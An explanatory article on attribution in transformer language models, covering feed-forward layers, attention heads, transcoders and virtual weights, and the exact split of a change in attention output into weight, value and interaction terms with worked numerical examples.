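# Attributing attention layers: separating changed attention weights from changed values

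## What attention and feed-forward layers compute, and what attribution asks

Attribution means working out how much each part of a model contributed to one of its outputs. In a language model, the parts may be whole layers, single units inside a layer, or positions in the prompt, and the output is usually the number the model assigns to a candidate next word. Attribution methods are part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Almost all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Feed-forward layers process each position in the text separately, while attention layers carry information from one position to another. Attribution is harder through attention layers, as their equations show.

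### The residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens (Taylor, 2024, *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*). Each position has a running vector, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and much later work on attention uses the paper's terms.

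Layers only add to the stream, so the vector at any position is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all layers so far. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix to get each vocabulary token's logit, the raw number that it later converts into a probability. Each logit is therefore also a sum, with a separate term for each layer's output, and attribution can start from those terms.

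One complication is that layers read a normalised copy of the stream, and the normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues fold the fixed parts of this step into the neighbouring weights and treat the division as a variable rescaling. Below, x_i is the normalised vector that a layer reads at position i.

### The feed-forward layer

A feed-forward layer takes the vector x at one position and passes it to a few thousand hidden units, also called neurons. Unit k has a learned input vector w_k. It takes the dot product of w_k with x, adds a constant b_k, and applies an activation function φ, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, h_k, is the unit's activation. The unit also has a learned output vector u_k, and the layer's output is the sum of these output vectors, each scaled by its activation, plus a constant vector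 c:

h_k = φ(w_k · x + b_k)

m(x) = Σ_k h_k u_k + c

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read this equation as a kind of lookup. The input vector w_k is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and u_k is the value the layer retrieves when the pattern turns up. In their illustration, one unit responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its output vector favours "while" as the next word. Lookups overlap heavily in practice. In the 16-layer model they studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer. (The names are unlucky, since attention has keys and values as well. Here they are parameters, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values afresh on every input.)

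Many newer models use a gated design, in which each neuron has two input vectors and multiplies the two results together (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). This complicates the calculation of h_k, but a neuron still adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

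### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads' outputs simply add up, so it is enough to follow one of them. Take a destination position i and the source positions j that the head can read from, which in these models means i itself and everything before it. The head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices:

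q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_j = W_K x_j,  v_j = W_V x_j

These are the query at the destination, and the key and the value vector at each source. All three are short, 64 numbers each in GPT-2. The head compares the query with each key by a dot product and divides by the square root of their length, d_head. That number is the attention score:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head

A softmax then turns the scores at position i into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

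a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

If three source positions have scores 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last score then rises from 0 to 2 and the others stay the same, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first position loses more than a third of its weight, even though its own key and score haven't changed, because every weight depends on every score. The full table of a head's weights on one input is its attention pattern.

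In the last two steps the head averages the value vectors using these weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream. *LIG* (2026) gives the same equations, up to the average, with the bias terms that some models add. Nothing nonlinear happens between W_V and W_O, so the two matrices merge into one, W_OV = W_O W_V, and the head's whole output is

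y_i = Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j

| Symbol | Meaning | Parameter or input-dependent? |
|---|---|---|
| w_k, u_k | input and output vectors of a feed-forward unit | parameter |
| h_k | activation of that unit | depends on the input |
| W_OV | value and output matrices of a head, multiplied together | parameter |
| x_j | normalised residual stream at source position j | depends on the input |
| a_ij | attention weight from destination i to source j | depends on the input |

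The equation for y_i would be linear in x if a_ij were constant, but a_ij comes out of the softmax, which depends on the residual stream at position i and at every source position.

### The QK and OV circuits

We can merge the query and key matrices in the same way. If we define W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, the score is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head. Two matrices, W_QK and W_OV, then describe the head. Elhage and colleagues call the path through W_QK the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the path through W_OV the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a position it attends to. For a given attention weight, the OV circuit's output depends only on the source position.

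Elhage and colleagues report frequently seeing errors in small one-layer models that illustrate the division between the QK and OV circuits. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's output doesn't depend on which word attended to "keep", so the same head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

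Whether the QK or the OV circuit is harder to understand depends on what one wants to know. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) treats the QK circuit as already legible, because anyone can plot an attention pattern, and treats the OV circuit as the opaque half. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) face nearly the opposite problem, because their attribution graphs account for what attention moved between positions but not for why the model moved it. A plotted pattern shows only the result of the QK circuit. It can show that a head attended to "keep", but not which properties of "keep" and "in" produced the high score.

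*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists further reasons why heads are harder to visualise than neurons. A head has high rank, meaning it can copy many independent directions at once, while a neuron writes only one. The head's activity also spreads over the whole context.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Many neurons respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often use features instead of neurons as the units for attribution. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents a recognisable concept, and it usually involves many neurons.

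A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the standard tool for finding features. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few of them at a time.

A transcoder is similar in design to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Each of its features has an encoder vector, which sets how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) inspected 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. A later variant, the cross-layer transcoder, also learns to predict contributions to the outputs of later feed-forward layers.

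Researchers now disagree about whether learned features are needed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons write as well as what activates them, and reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This dispute matters little for the problem with attention, because neurons and transcoder features both write a fixed direction with varying strength, and an attention head contains no ready-made unit of that sort.

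### Three questions that attribution can ask

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines component attribution as giving each component of a model a numerical score for its contribution to the output on a particular input. This definition covers questions with quite different answers.

One can ask what contributed on this input. Choose a direction r that matters downstream, for instance the row of the unembedding that produces the logit for "Rome", or the encoder vector of a later transcoder feature. The contribution of source position j, through one head, is then

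a_ij (r · W_OV x_j)

and adding these up over all j gives the head's entire direct contribution along r. This takes a single run of the model and no comparison. Dunefsky and colleagues derive this formula for transcoder features, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) reuses it. Both label the first factor an attention "score", but the sum only comes out right if it is the number after the softmax, the attention weight.

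Attribution can also explain why a model's outputs differ between two inputs. The usual method is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another run and measures the effect on the output. In the example in *PatchLens* (2026), the model runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in". It then runs on the Colosseum prompt again, with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference.

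Patching cannot detect what the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads with one about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any that establish that the answer should be a country. Such a component could write the same large vector on both prompts, contributing heavily to each answer but nothing to the difference between them.

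The most ambitious goal of attribution is to determine what the parameters imply for all inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues explain why somebody would want this. Patching on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without that effect. Similarly, Luger and colleagues cite an attention head that predicted the next item in an ordered sequence on a purpose-built dataset, but also copied, compared and produced acronyms on more general text.

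Reading the weights directly might provide an answer, because weights describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two appear (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). But a large weight may describe an effect that never occurs. In Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the computed connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the connected features were never active together.

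For a feed-forward unit, the three questions have closely related answers. Its contribution along r on one input is h_k (u_k · r). Between two inputs, only h_k changes. Across all inputs, u_k · r is a constant computable from the parameters without running the model. An attention head has no such constant. The matrix W_OV is fixed, but the vector it produces from position j depends on x_j, and the weight a_ij on that vector depends on x_i and every source position. When the input changes, the weights and the vectors they average usually change together, so a change in the head's output combines the effect of the changed weights, the effect of the changed vectors, and an interaction between the two.

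## Fixed-weight analysis of feed-forward layers, and where it breaks for attention

Since only the activations h_k of a feed-forward layer vary with the input, a change in the layer's output splits exactly into one term per unit. With Δ for the difference between two runs,

Δm = Σ_k Δh_k u_k

Along a direction r that matters downstream, unit k contributes Δh_k (u_k · r) to the change in the layer's output, and these contributions sum to the whole change along r. Fixed-weight analysis computes products such as u_k · r from the parameters, without using a particular input.

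### The layer as a memory

Geva and colleagues reached this form of the equation by comparing the feed-forward layer with an older design, the neural memory, which matches its input against stored keys and returns a mixture of stored values. The only difference they found is that a neural memory passes the matches through a softmax, which makes the coefficients on the values sum to one, and a feed-forward layer doesn't. Each h_k in a feed-forward layer therefore depends only on x and on the unit's own parameters, so a stronger match for one unit doesn't lower the coefficients of the others. In an attention head, by contrast, more weight on one source position leaves less for the others.

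A unit's output vector can be hard to interpret even though it is fixed. Geva and colleagues turned each unit's output vector into a ranking of the vocabulary, which doesn't depend on how strongly the unit activates. They then checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed the text that activated the unit most. In the lower ten layers of their 16-layer model, this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose to about 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A layer's output can be split exactly into contributions from its units, but they found that in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every unit in it.

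The same sum is still the usual starting point, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

### From one feature to a later one

A single number describes the connection between transcoder features in two layers. Suppose an earlier feature s has activation z_s and decoder vector d_s, and a later feature t at the same position has encoder vector e_t. Dunefsky and colleagues derive the contribution of s to t as follows.

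1. Feature t activates at ReLU(e_t · x + b_t), where x is the residual stream that its layer reads. If t is active, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so what matters is e_t · x.
2. The stream x is a sum of earlier outputs, so e_t · x is a sum too, and one of its terms is e_t · m, where m is the output of the earlier feed-forward layer.
3. If the transcoder is accurate, m is close to Σ_s z_s d_s plus a constant. The contribution of s is therefore

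z_s (d_s · e_t)

Only the first factor depends on the input. If the fixed product is 0.5, then s contributes 1.5 to t on every prompt where s has activation 3.

SAE features on either side of a feed-forward layer don't allow fixed-weight analysis, because the layer's response to a small change in its input varies from prompt to prompt. With a transcoder, the nonlinearity is inside z_s.

The derivation also lets one inspect a feature without any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a feature's encoder vector by the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary, which they call a de-embedding. For one feature in GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for Polish and similar surnames.

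The constant 1.5 depends on two approximations. First, Dunefsky and colleagues treat normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the vector's length before and after the step. Second, the transcoder itself can be a rough approximation of the feed-forward layer. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, trained transcoders on a language model that identifies cell types from ranked lists of genes. Replacing all the feed-forward layers with transcoders raised the model's loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while deleting the layers raised it to 12.67. The transcoders had therefore captured much of what the layers do, but fixed products computed from them describe a noticeably worse model than the original.

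### The same feature through an attention head

Now suppose that s is active at an earlier position j, t is at a later position i, and an attention head connects them. The contribution becomes

a_ij z_s (e_t · W_OV d_s)

The last factor, which we call the OV product, is again fixed. We set it to 0.5, the same as the direct product above, and keep the activation at 3.

| Route from s to t | Activation | Fixed product | Attention weight | Contribution |
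|---|---|---|---|---|
| same position, through the residual stream | 3 | 0.5 | none | 1.5 |
| through a head that attends strongly to j | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| through a head that barely attends to j | 3 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The two contributions through the head differ by a factor of 45, although the feature, its activation and the OV matrix are identical. We therefore cannot tell from W_OV which contribution will occur.

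The feed-forward connection is not fully constant either, because z_s depends on the input. But z_s has one value per position, and that value scales all of the source feature's outgoing connections equally. The attention weight differs for every head and destination, so knowing exactly how often and how strongly s activates is not enough to determine how much of it reaches t.

Part of the analysis still applies to attention. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply e_t by the transpose of W_OV, which gives a vector that acts like an encoder at the source position. De-embedding this vector shows which tokens would activate t most if the head attended to them. To trace the influence further back, they hold the attention weights at their recorded values, because earlier components influence the head through its QK circuit as well as its OV circuit.

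### Limits within the feed-forward layers

Even without attention, fixed products work less neatly in practice than in the derivation, because the sum over units divides up the layer's output but doesn't explain the activations. Suppose two earlier features each add 2 to the input of a unit whose constant is −3. Either feature alone brings the unit's input to −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, while both together produce an activation of 1. The fixed products are the same whether one feature is present or both are.

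In gated layers, the activation is itself a product of two input-dependent factors. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the formula for a widely used version, SwiGLU, with a gate vector w_gate and a linear input vector w_in:

h = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use it. If the first factor goes from 2 to 3 and the second from 1 to 4, the activation goes from 2 to 12, and neither factor can take credit for all of the increase. A gated neuron therefore has, in miniature, the same difficulty as attention. But the product only scales a fixed vector, so the contribution of the neuron as a whole remains well defined.

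*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that the inputs of a gated neuron are also simpler than they look when the neuron is strongly active. For a large positive gate input g, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to g times the other input, u. That product equals ((u + g)² − (u − g)²)/4. When u is positive, the first square dominates and the neuron responds mainly to the direction w_in + w_gate. When u is negative, it responds mainly to w_in − w_gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign of u, that write in opposite directions. They compared these with the features of 13 open-source transcoders. In the later layers, transcoder features that closely matched a single neuron in both what they read and what they wrote typically accounted for about half or more of all transcoder activations.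 For those features, at least, the fixed products describe something in both the original model and the transcoder.

Interference is a more serious limit. Ameisen and colleagues call the fixed product between two features a virtual weight, since no single model parameter stores it. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular, and nearly every pair has some nonzero virtual weight. For a feature that made a small model name a game, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that their team studied attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid this problem.

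Turner and colleagues found an interference weight in a one-layer transformer they had trained. The model could complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the token "E" has to follow "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token favoured "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight had an effect, it made the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude, so discarding the small ones doesn't solve the problem. Ranking weights by their estimated effect on the output worked much better. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But they had to estimate those effects on about 537 million tokens of text, so the ranking depends on that text as well as on the weights.

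### Bringing the data back in

Ameisen and colleagues had earlier tried a cheaper correction, which multiplies each virtual weight V_st by a measure of how often the two features are active together. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA_st = (E[z_t z_s] / E[z_t]) V_st

Here E is an average over a dataset. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by how strongly the target is active. If two features never activate together, the fraction is zero and cancels even a very large virtual weight. For the game feature, this weighting removed many of the unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a link from a feature for ultimate frisbee.

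The correction can also outweigh the virtual weight. A virtual weight of 0.1 with a fraction of 30 gives a TWERA of 3, while a virtual weight of 1 with a fraction of 2 gives only 2. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny virtual weights with large TWERA values, and *Circuit Insights* objects that the result then depends heavily on the choice of dataset. TWERA also handles inhibition badly, because if s reliably switches t off, the two are rarely active together and the formula shrinks the connection.

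Restricting the domain is another option. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, or one ending in 7 to one ending in 8, fed into a feature for answers ending in 5. This works well for arithmetic, where one can list every input, but few other tasks allow that.

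*Circuit Insights* tries to rely more on the weights, with a method called WeightLens that describes transcoder features by the tokens that activate them. WeightLens keeps only connections that are statistical outliers, both from token vectors and from earlier features, and collects the tokens they point to as candidates. It then runs the model on each candidate alone and discards those that fail to activate the feature. The method produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. On the metrics for how clearly a description identifies what activates a feature, these descriptions matched or outperformed those that a language model wrote from examples of activating text. They did worse on whether the feature responds only to what the description covers.

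The check on single tokens is necessary. One Gemma feature activates on the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct weights to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. The useful connection came from an earlier feature that responds to "all" directly.

The one-token check also can't always distinguish a real connection from interference. Another Gemma feature activates on code for drawing plots with the Python library matplotlib, and a feature for words like "plots" and "plotted" has a strong weight into it. Yet those words alone don't activate the matplotlib feature. The connection may be interference, or it may be real but depend on attention bringing in information from the surrounding code, which a one-token test omits.

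### When attention carries part of the connection

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path between features. Some run straight through the residual stream, some run through the OV circuits of attention heads, and some pass through other features. The virtual weight covers only the first kind. A map of virtual weights between feed-forward features therefore omits every connection between positions, which can make the rest of the map misleading.

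Turner and colleagues found a clear case in their one-layer model. One feature activated strongly on newline tokens, mostly inside repetitive blocks of code. But its largest positive direct weights came from the vectors that encode a token's position in the text, while the weight from the newline token was one of many weak ones. Judged by its direct weights alone, the feature looks like a position detector. However, position also affects the feature through the attention layer's OV circuits, in the opposite direction. When Turner and colleagues measured both contributions on 271 texts, they nearly cancelled, leaving a roughly constant sum. Studying only the feed-forward connections would therefore have produced a wrong explanation, with no sign in those connections of the error.

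Ameisen and colleagues see two obstacles to the obvious remedy of adding a separate virtual weight for each head to the map. First, the extra weights are useful only if one also understands when each head attends where. Second, information can pass through several heads in a row, so single-head weights aren't enough. With twelve heads per layer, as in GPT-2, two attention layers already give 144 two-head routes between a given pair of features.

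CircuitLens, the companion method to WeightLens in *Circuit Insights*, uses activations as well as weights to analyze features that depend on context. It runs the model on text and records where a feature activates. For each activation, it uses the formula with a_ij to find the combinations of head and source token that made unusually large contributions, then masks the rest of the text. One feature in the middle of Gemma-2-2B activated on seemingly unrelated words. The tokens that contributed through attention showed that these words referred to things that the text had already mentioned, or that it marked with words such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter".

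This takes more compute than reading a matrix. Recording activations over 24 million tokens took about five hours on one A100 GPU, and analysing the inputs of a thousand features took about eight more. Like attribution graphs, the method also doesn't explain the attention weights.

### Tables of QK and OV connections

One can still read a good deal about attention from the weights, provided one reads it as a list of possibilities. For each head, two tables cover the possible connections between features. An entry in the OV table is the product e_t · W_OV d_s from the example above. An entry in the QK table takes the query that one feature's decoder vector would produce and the key that another's would produce, and multiplies them:

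T_ab = (W_Q d_a) · (W_K d_b) / √d_head

Feature a is on the query side, at the destination, and feature b is on the key side, at the source. A positive entry means the head attends more to b when a is present, other things being equal.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compute these queries and keys for SAE features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, using only the attention layer directly after the SAE. They do this because a feature can have a precise role in directing attention without corresponding to any recognisable token, and a list of the tokens such a feature promotes would not show what it does. They find that features take part in attention most in the middle layers. To test predictions from the weights, they set a feature's activation to zero on a prompt where it is active and observe what changes downstream, which again requires running the model.

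The tables are large. Turner and colleagues' one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights, including its QK and OV connections. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, one table for one head has about 268 million entries. Interference affects these entries just as it affects direct virtual weights.

Tables like these are useful for generating hypotheses and for ruling things out. If the OV product between two features is close to zero, that head can't carry much from one to the other, however strongly it attends. A large entry is much weaker evidence. The OV table, for instance, omits the attention weight, which can shrink the effect to almost nothing, as in the 45-fold example. Reading the two tables together doesn't solve this, because the feature that attracts a head's attention may not be the one the head copies. Whether the two features tend to occur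 at the same position depends on the text and can't be read from the weights.

QK entries leave out even more. A pair of features contributes z_a z_b T_ab to the attention score, so its contribution depends on two activations at two positions. Liu and Deng also normalise each feature's vector separately, whereas the model normalises the whole residual stream. Many models, including Llama and Gemma, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the same two features can raise the attention score at one distance but not at another.

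The softmax then converts scores into attention weights, so the effect of a feature pair also depends on the scores of the other positions. Suppose a pair of features has an entry of 0.1 and activations of 4 and 5, so that it adds 2 to the score of a source position that would otherwise have a score of 0. If the only other position also has a score of 0, the source's attention weight rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If the other position has a score of 6, the weight rises from about 0.002 to 0.018, and the source still receives little attention. If both positions contain the key-side feature at the same strength, both scores rise by 2 and the attention weights don't change.

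## Splitting a change in attention output into weights, values and their interaction

A source position with a large attention weight does not necessarily contribute a lot to the output, because the vectors being averaged can differ in length or direction. Researchers have often assumed that it does, and have interpreted heads by plotting the attention weights obtained from running the model on an input.

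### What attention weights leave out

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) studies BERT, an early transformer from Google, and measures the length of each weighted vector a_ij W_OV x_j instead of the weight a_ij alone. A head's output is the sum of these vectors, so the size of each contribution depends on both the weight and the vector it multiplies. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5.

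This resolved a puzzle about the separator token that BERT places at the end of each passage. Earlier work had found that many heads give this token very large weights, yet changing those weights barely affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the token's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. A head's weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put weight somewhere, and putting it on a token with a short vector adds little to the output.

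They also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight, or the one with the longest weighted vector. They then compared the pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using lengths.

Length ignores direction, however, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add a factor for direction:

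c_ij = a_ij × (‖W_OV x_j‖ / ‖y_i‖) × cos(y_i, W_OV x_j)

This is the earlier formula a_ij (r · W_OV x_j), where r is the head's own output y_i divided by its squared length. The contribution weights at a position sum to one, like attention weights, but a source whose vector W_OV x_j has a negative dot product with the output gets a negative weight. A second version uses the combined output of all heads in the layer as y_i.

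With that version, the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B received 71% of the attention on average but made only 14% of the contribution. To check the measure, Cunningham and Cirone set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. On maths problems, in all four models tested, contribution weights identified both important and unimportant tokens better than attention weights or vector lengths did, and adding direction helped more than adding length had.

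They kept tokens like the first one, known as attention sinks, out of the main removal test. In a separate experiment, they gradually shrank the first token's value vector, and the model's predictions got steadily worse. The first token's vectors point slightly against those of other tokens, and Cunningham and Cirone argue that this cancels the noise that accumulates from many small attention weights. So the model's predictions can depend on a token that contributes little to the output.

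All of these measures describe a single run, so they can't show whether changed weights or changed vectors caused a difference between two runs.

### The exact split

Consider one head at one destination position, and drop the index i. Before the output matrix W_O, the head's output is the average o = Σ_j a_j v_j. We can leave W_O out, because it is the same in both runs and we can apply it to each term afterwards. If the weights change by Δa_j and the value vectors by Δv_j, multiplying out the new average and subtracting the old one gives

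Δo = Σ_j a_j Δv_j + Σ_j Δa_j v_j + Σ_j Δa_j Δv_j

The value term, Σ_j a_j Δv_j, is the change in output if only the values had changed. The weight term, Σ_j Δa_j v_j, is the change if only the weights had changed. The interaction term, Σ_j Δa_j Δv_j, is zero unless both changed. The three terms add up exactly to the total change in output, however large the changes in weights and values are.

Suppose the head reads two source positions, and each value is a single number. The weights go from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.7) and the values from (1, 5) to (2, 9). The output rises from 1.8 to 6.9, an increase of 5.1, which splits as follows:

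- value term: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6
- weight term: −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.0
- interaction term: −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1.5

The interaction is positive here because attention shifted towards the position whose value rose more. It can also be negative: if only the first position's value had risen, by 4, the value term would be 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the interaction would be −0.5 × 4 = −2.0, because attention shifted away from that position.

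### Measuring values relative to the output

The weight term is harder to divide between source positions. Taken term by term, the first position contributes −0.5 and the second 2.5. If we add 100 to both values in both runs, the shift in attention still raises the output by 2.0, but the two contributions become −50.5 and 52.5. These contributions mostly reflect the constant that both values share, which has no effect on their sum.

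The weights sum to one in both runs, so their changes sum to zero. Subtracting the same vector from every v_j therefore leaves the total unchanged. Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, subtract the head's old output:

Σ_j Δa_j v_j = Σ_j Δa_j (v_j − o)

The contributions are now −0.5 × (1 − 1.8) = 0.4 and 0.5 × (5 − 1.8) = 1.6, and adding 100 to every value doesn't change them. The first position's contribution is positive because its value was below the average of 1.8, so moving weight away from it raised the output.

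Subtracting some other average of the values would also remove the shared constant, but o fits how the softmax responds to a change in score. If one position's score rises and the others stay the same, the output moves towards that position's value, in proportion to v_j − o. If a position's value already equals the output, changing its score has no effect.

By the same reasoning, the interaction is zero if every value changes by the same amount, whatever happens to the weights. Huang and colleagues also derive a limit on its size: along any direction r, the interaction can't exceed half the sum of the absolute weight changes, multiplied by the gap between the largest and smallest value change along r. In the example, the limit is 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5. With only two source positions, the interaction always reaches the limit. With many positions it may be far smaller, and Huang and colleagues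 haven't measured how tight their error bounds are in practice.

### Four runs

We can measure the three terms by combining the weights from either run with the values from either run.

| | Old values | New values |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| New weights | 3.8 | 6.9 |

The value term is 3.4 − 1.8 = 1.6 and the weight term is 3.8 − 1.8 = 2.0. Subtracting both from the total change leaves the interaction, 6.9 − 3.4 − 3.8 + 1.8 = 1.5.

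Two of the four combinations of weights and values come from ordinary runs. The other two combine the weights recorded on one input with the values recorded on the other, which is a form of activation patching inside the head. Computing the head's output for these mixed cases takes only simple arithmetic, but measuring the effect on the model's final answer requires running the rest of the network on each of the four outputs.

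The split can then look quite different, because later layers add their own nonlinearities. Suppose a later unit passes on only the amount by which the head's output exceeds 3.5. The four results become 0, 0, 0.3 and 3.4, so the value term is 0, the weight term is 0.3 and the interaction is 3.1. The new values seem to do nothing on their own, although they raise the head's output by 1.6. An interaction measured at the final answer can therefore come from the attention head, later layers, or both.

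The split separates mechanisms inside the head, but it doesn't separate causes in the prompt. Replacing one word usually changes both the key and the value at its position, so it can contribute to all three terms.

### Who gets credit for the interaction

Many methods report only two numbers, one for weights and one for values, so they have to include the interaction in one or both. One way is to change the weights and values one after the other. Changing the values first raises the output from 1.8 to 3.4, while changing them after the weights raises it from 3.8 to 6.9.

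| Order of changes | Credit to values | Credit to weights |
|---|---|---|
| values first, then weights | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| weights first, then values | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| average of both orders | 2.35 | 2.75 |

Which cause looks more important depends on the order. With values first, the weights get more than twice as much credit as the values, but with weights first, the values get more credit.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, use a split of this kind. They added a vector for a concept to a model's hidden state at one of ten positions, without changing the text, and asked the model which position they had altered. To study the heads that influenced whether the model reported a change, they divided the change in each head's output into a value part (the value changes times the new attention weights) and a weight part (the weight changes times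 the old values). They state that this puts the whole interaction in the value part, as in the "weights first" row of the table.

In all three models, removing the value part reduced the accuracy of the reports more than removing the weight part did. The changed values therefore mattered when combined with the head's new weights, but they may not have mattered more than the changed weights on their own, because the value part also includes the interaction between the two changes.

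Averaging over both orders gives each cause its separate effect plus half of the interaction. This is the two-cause case of the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the members of a group by giving each member the amount they add on joining, averaged over every order in which the group could form.

An equal split has a useful symmetry. If we exchange the old and new runs, the credits only change sign, becoming −2.35 and −2.75. The unaveraged terms lack this symmetry. After the exchange, the value term is −3.1, the weight term is −3.5, and the interaction is still +1.5.

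The equal split is still a convention, because nothing in the head's computation assigns half of the 1.5 interaction to the values. The order of operations inside the head doesn't justify changing the weights first, either. Although the softmax has to finish before the head can average the values, the values don't depend on the weights, and both changed because the input did. Reporting 1.6, 2.0 and 1.5 separately avoids the choice, but leaves a third number that can't be attributed to the weights or the values alone.

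### How large the interaction is in practice

The choice of convention hardly matters when the interaction is small. Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-R*, measured the interaction for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt. They compared attention outputs on 64 questions about images, with and without eight worked examples before each question. The example tokens exist in only one of the two runs, so the split needs a fourth term for what each head reads directly from them.

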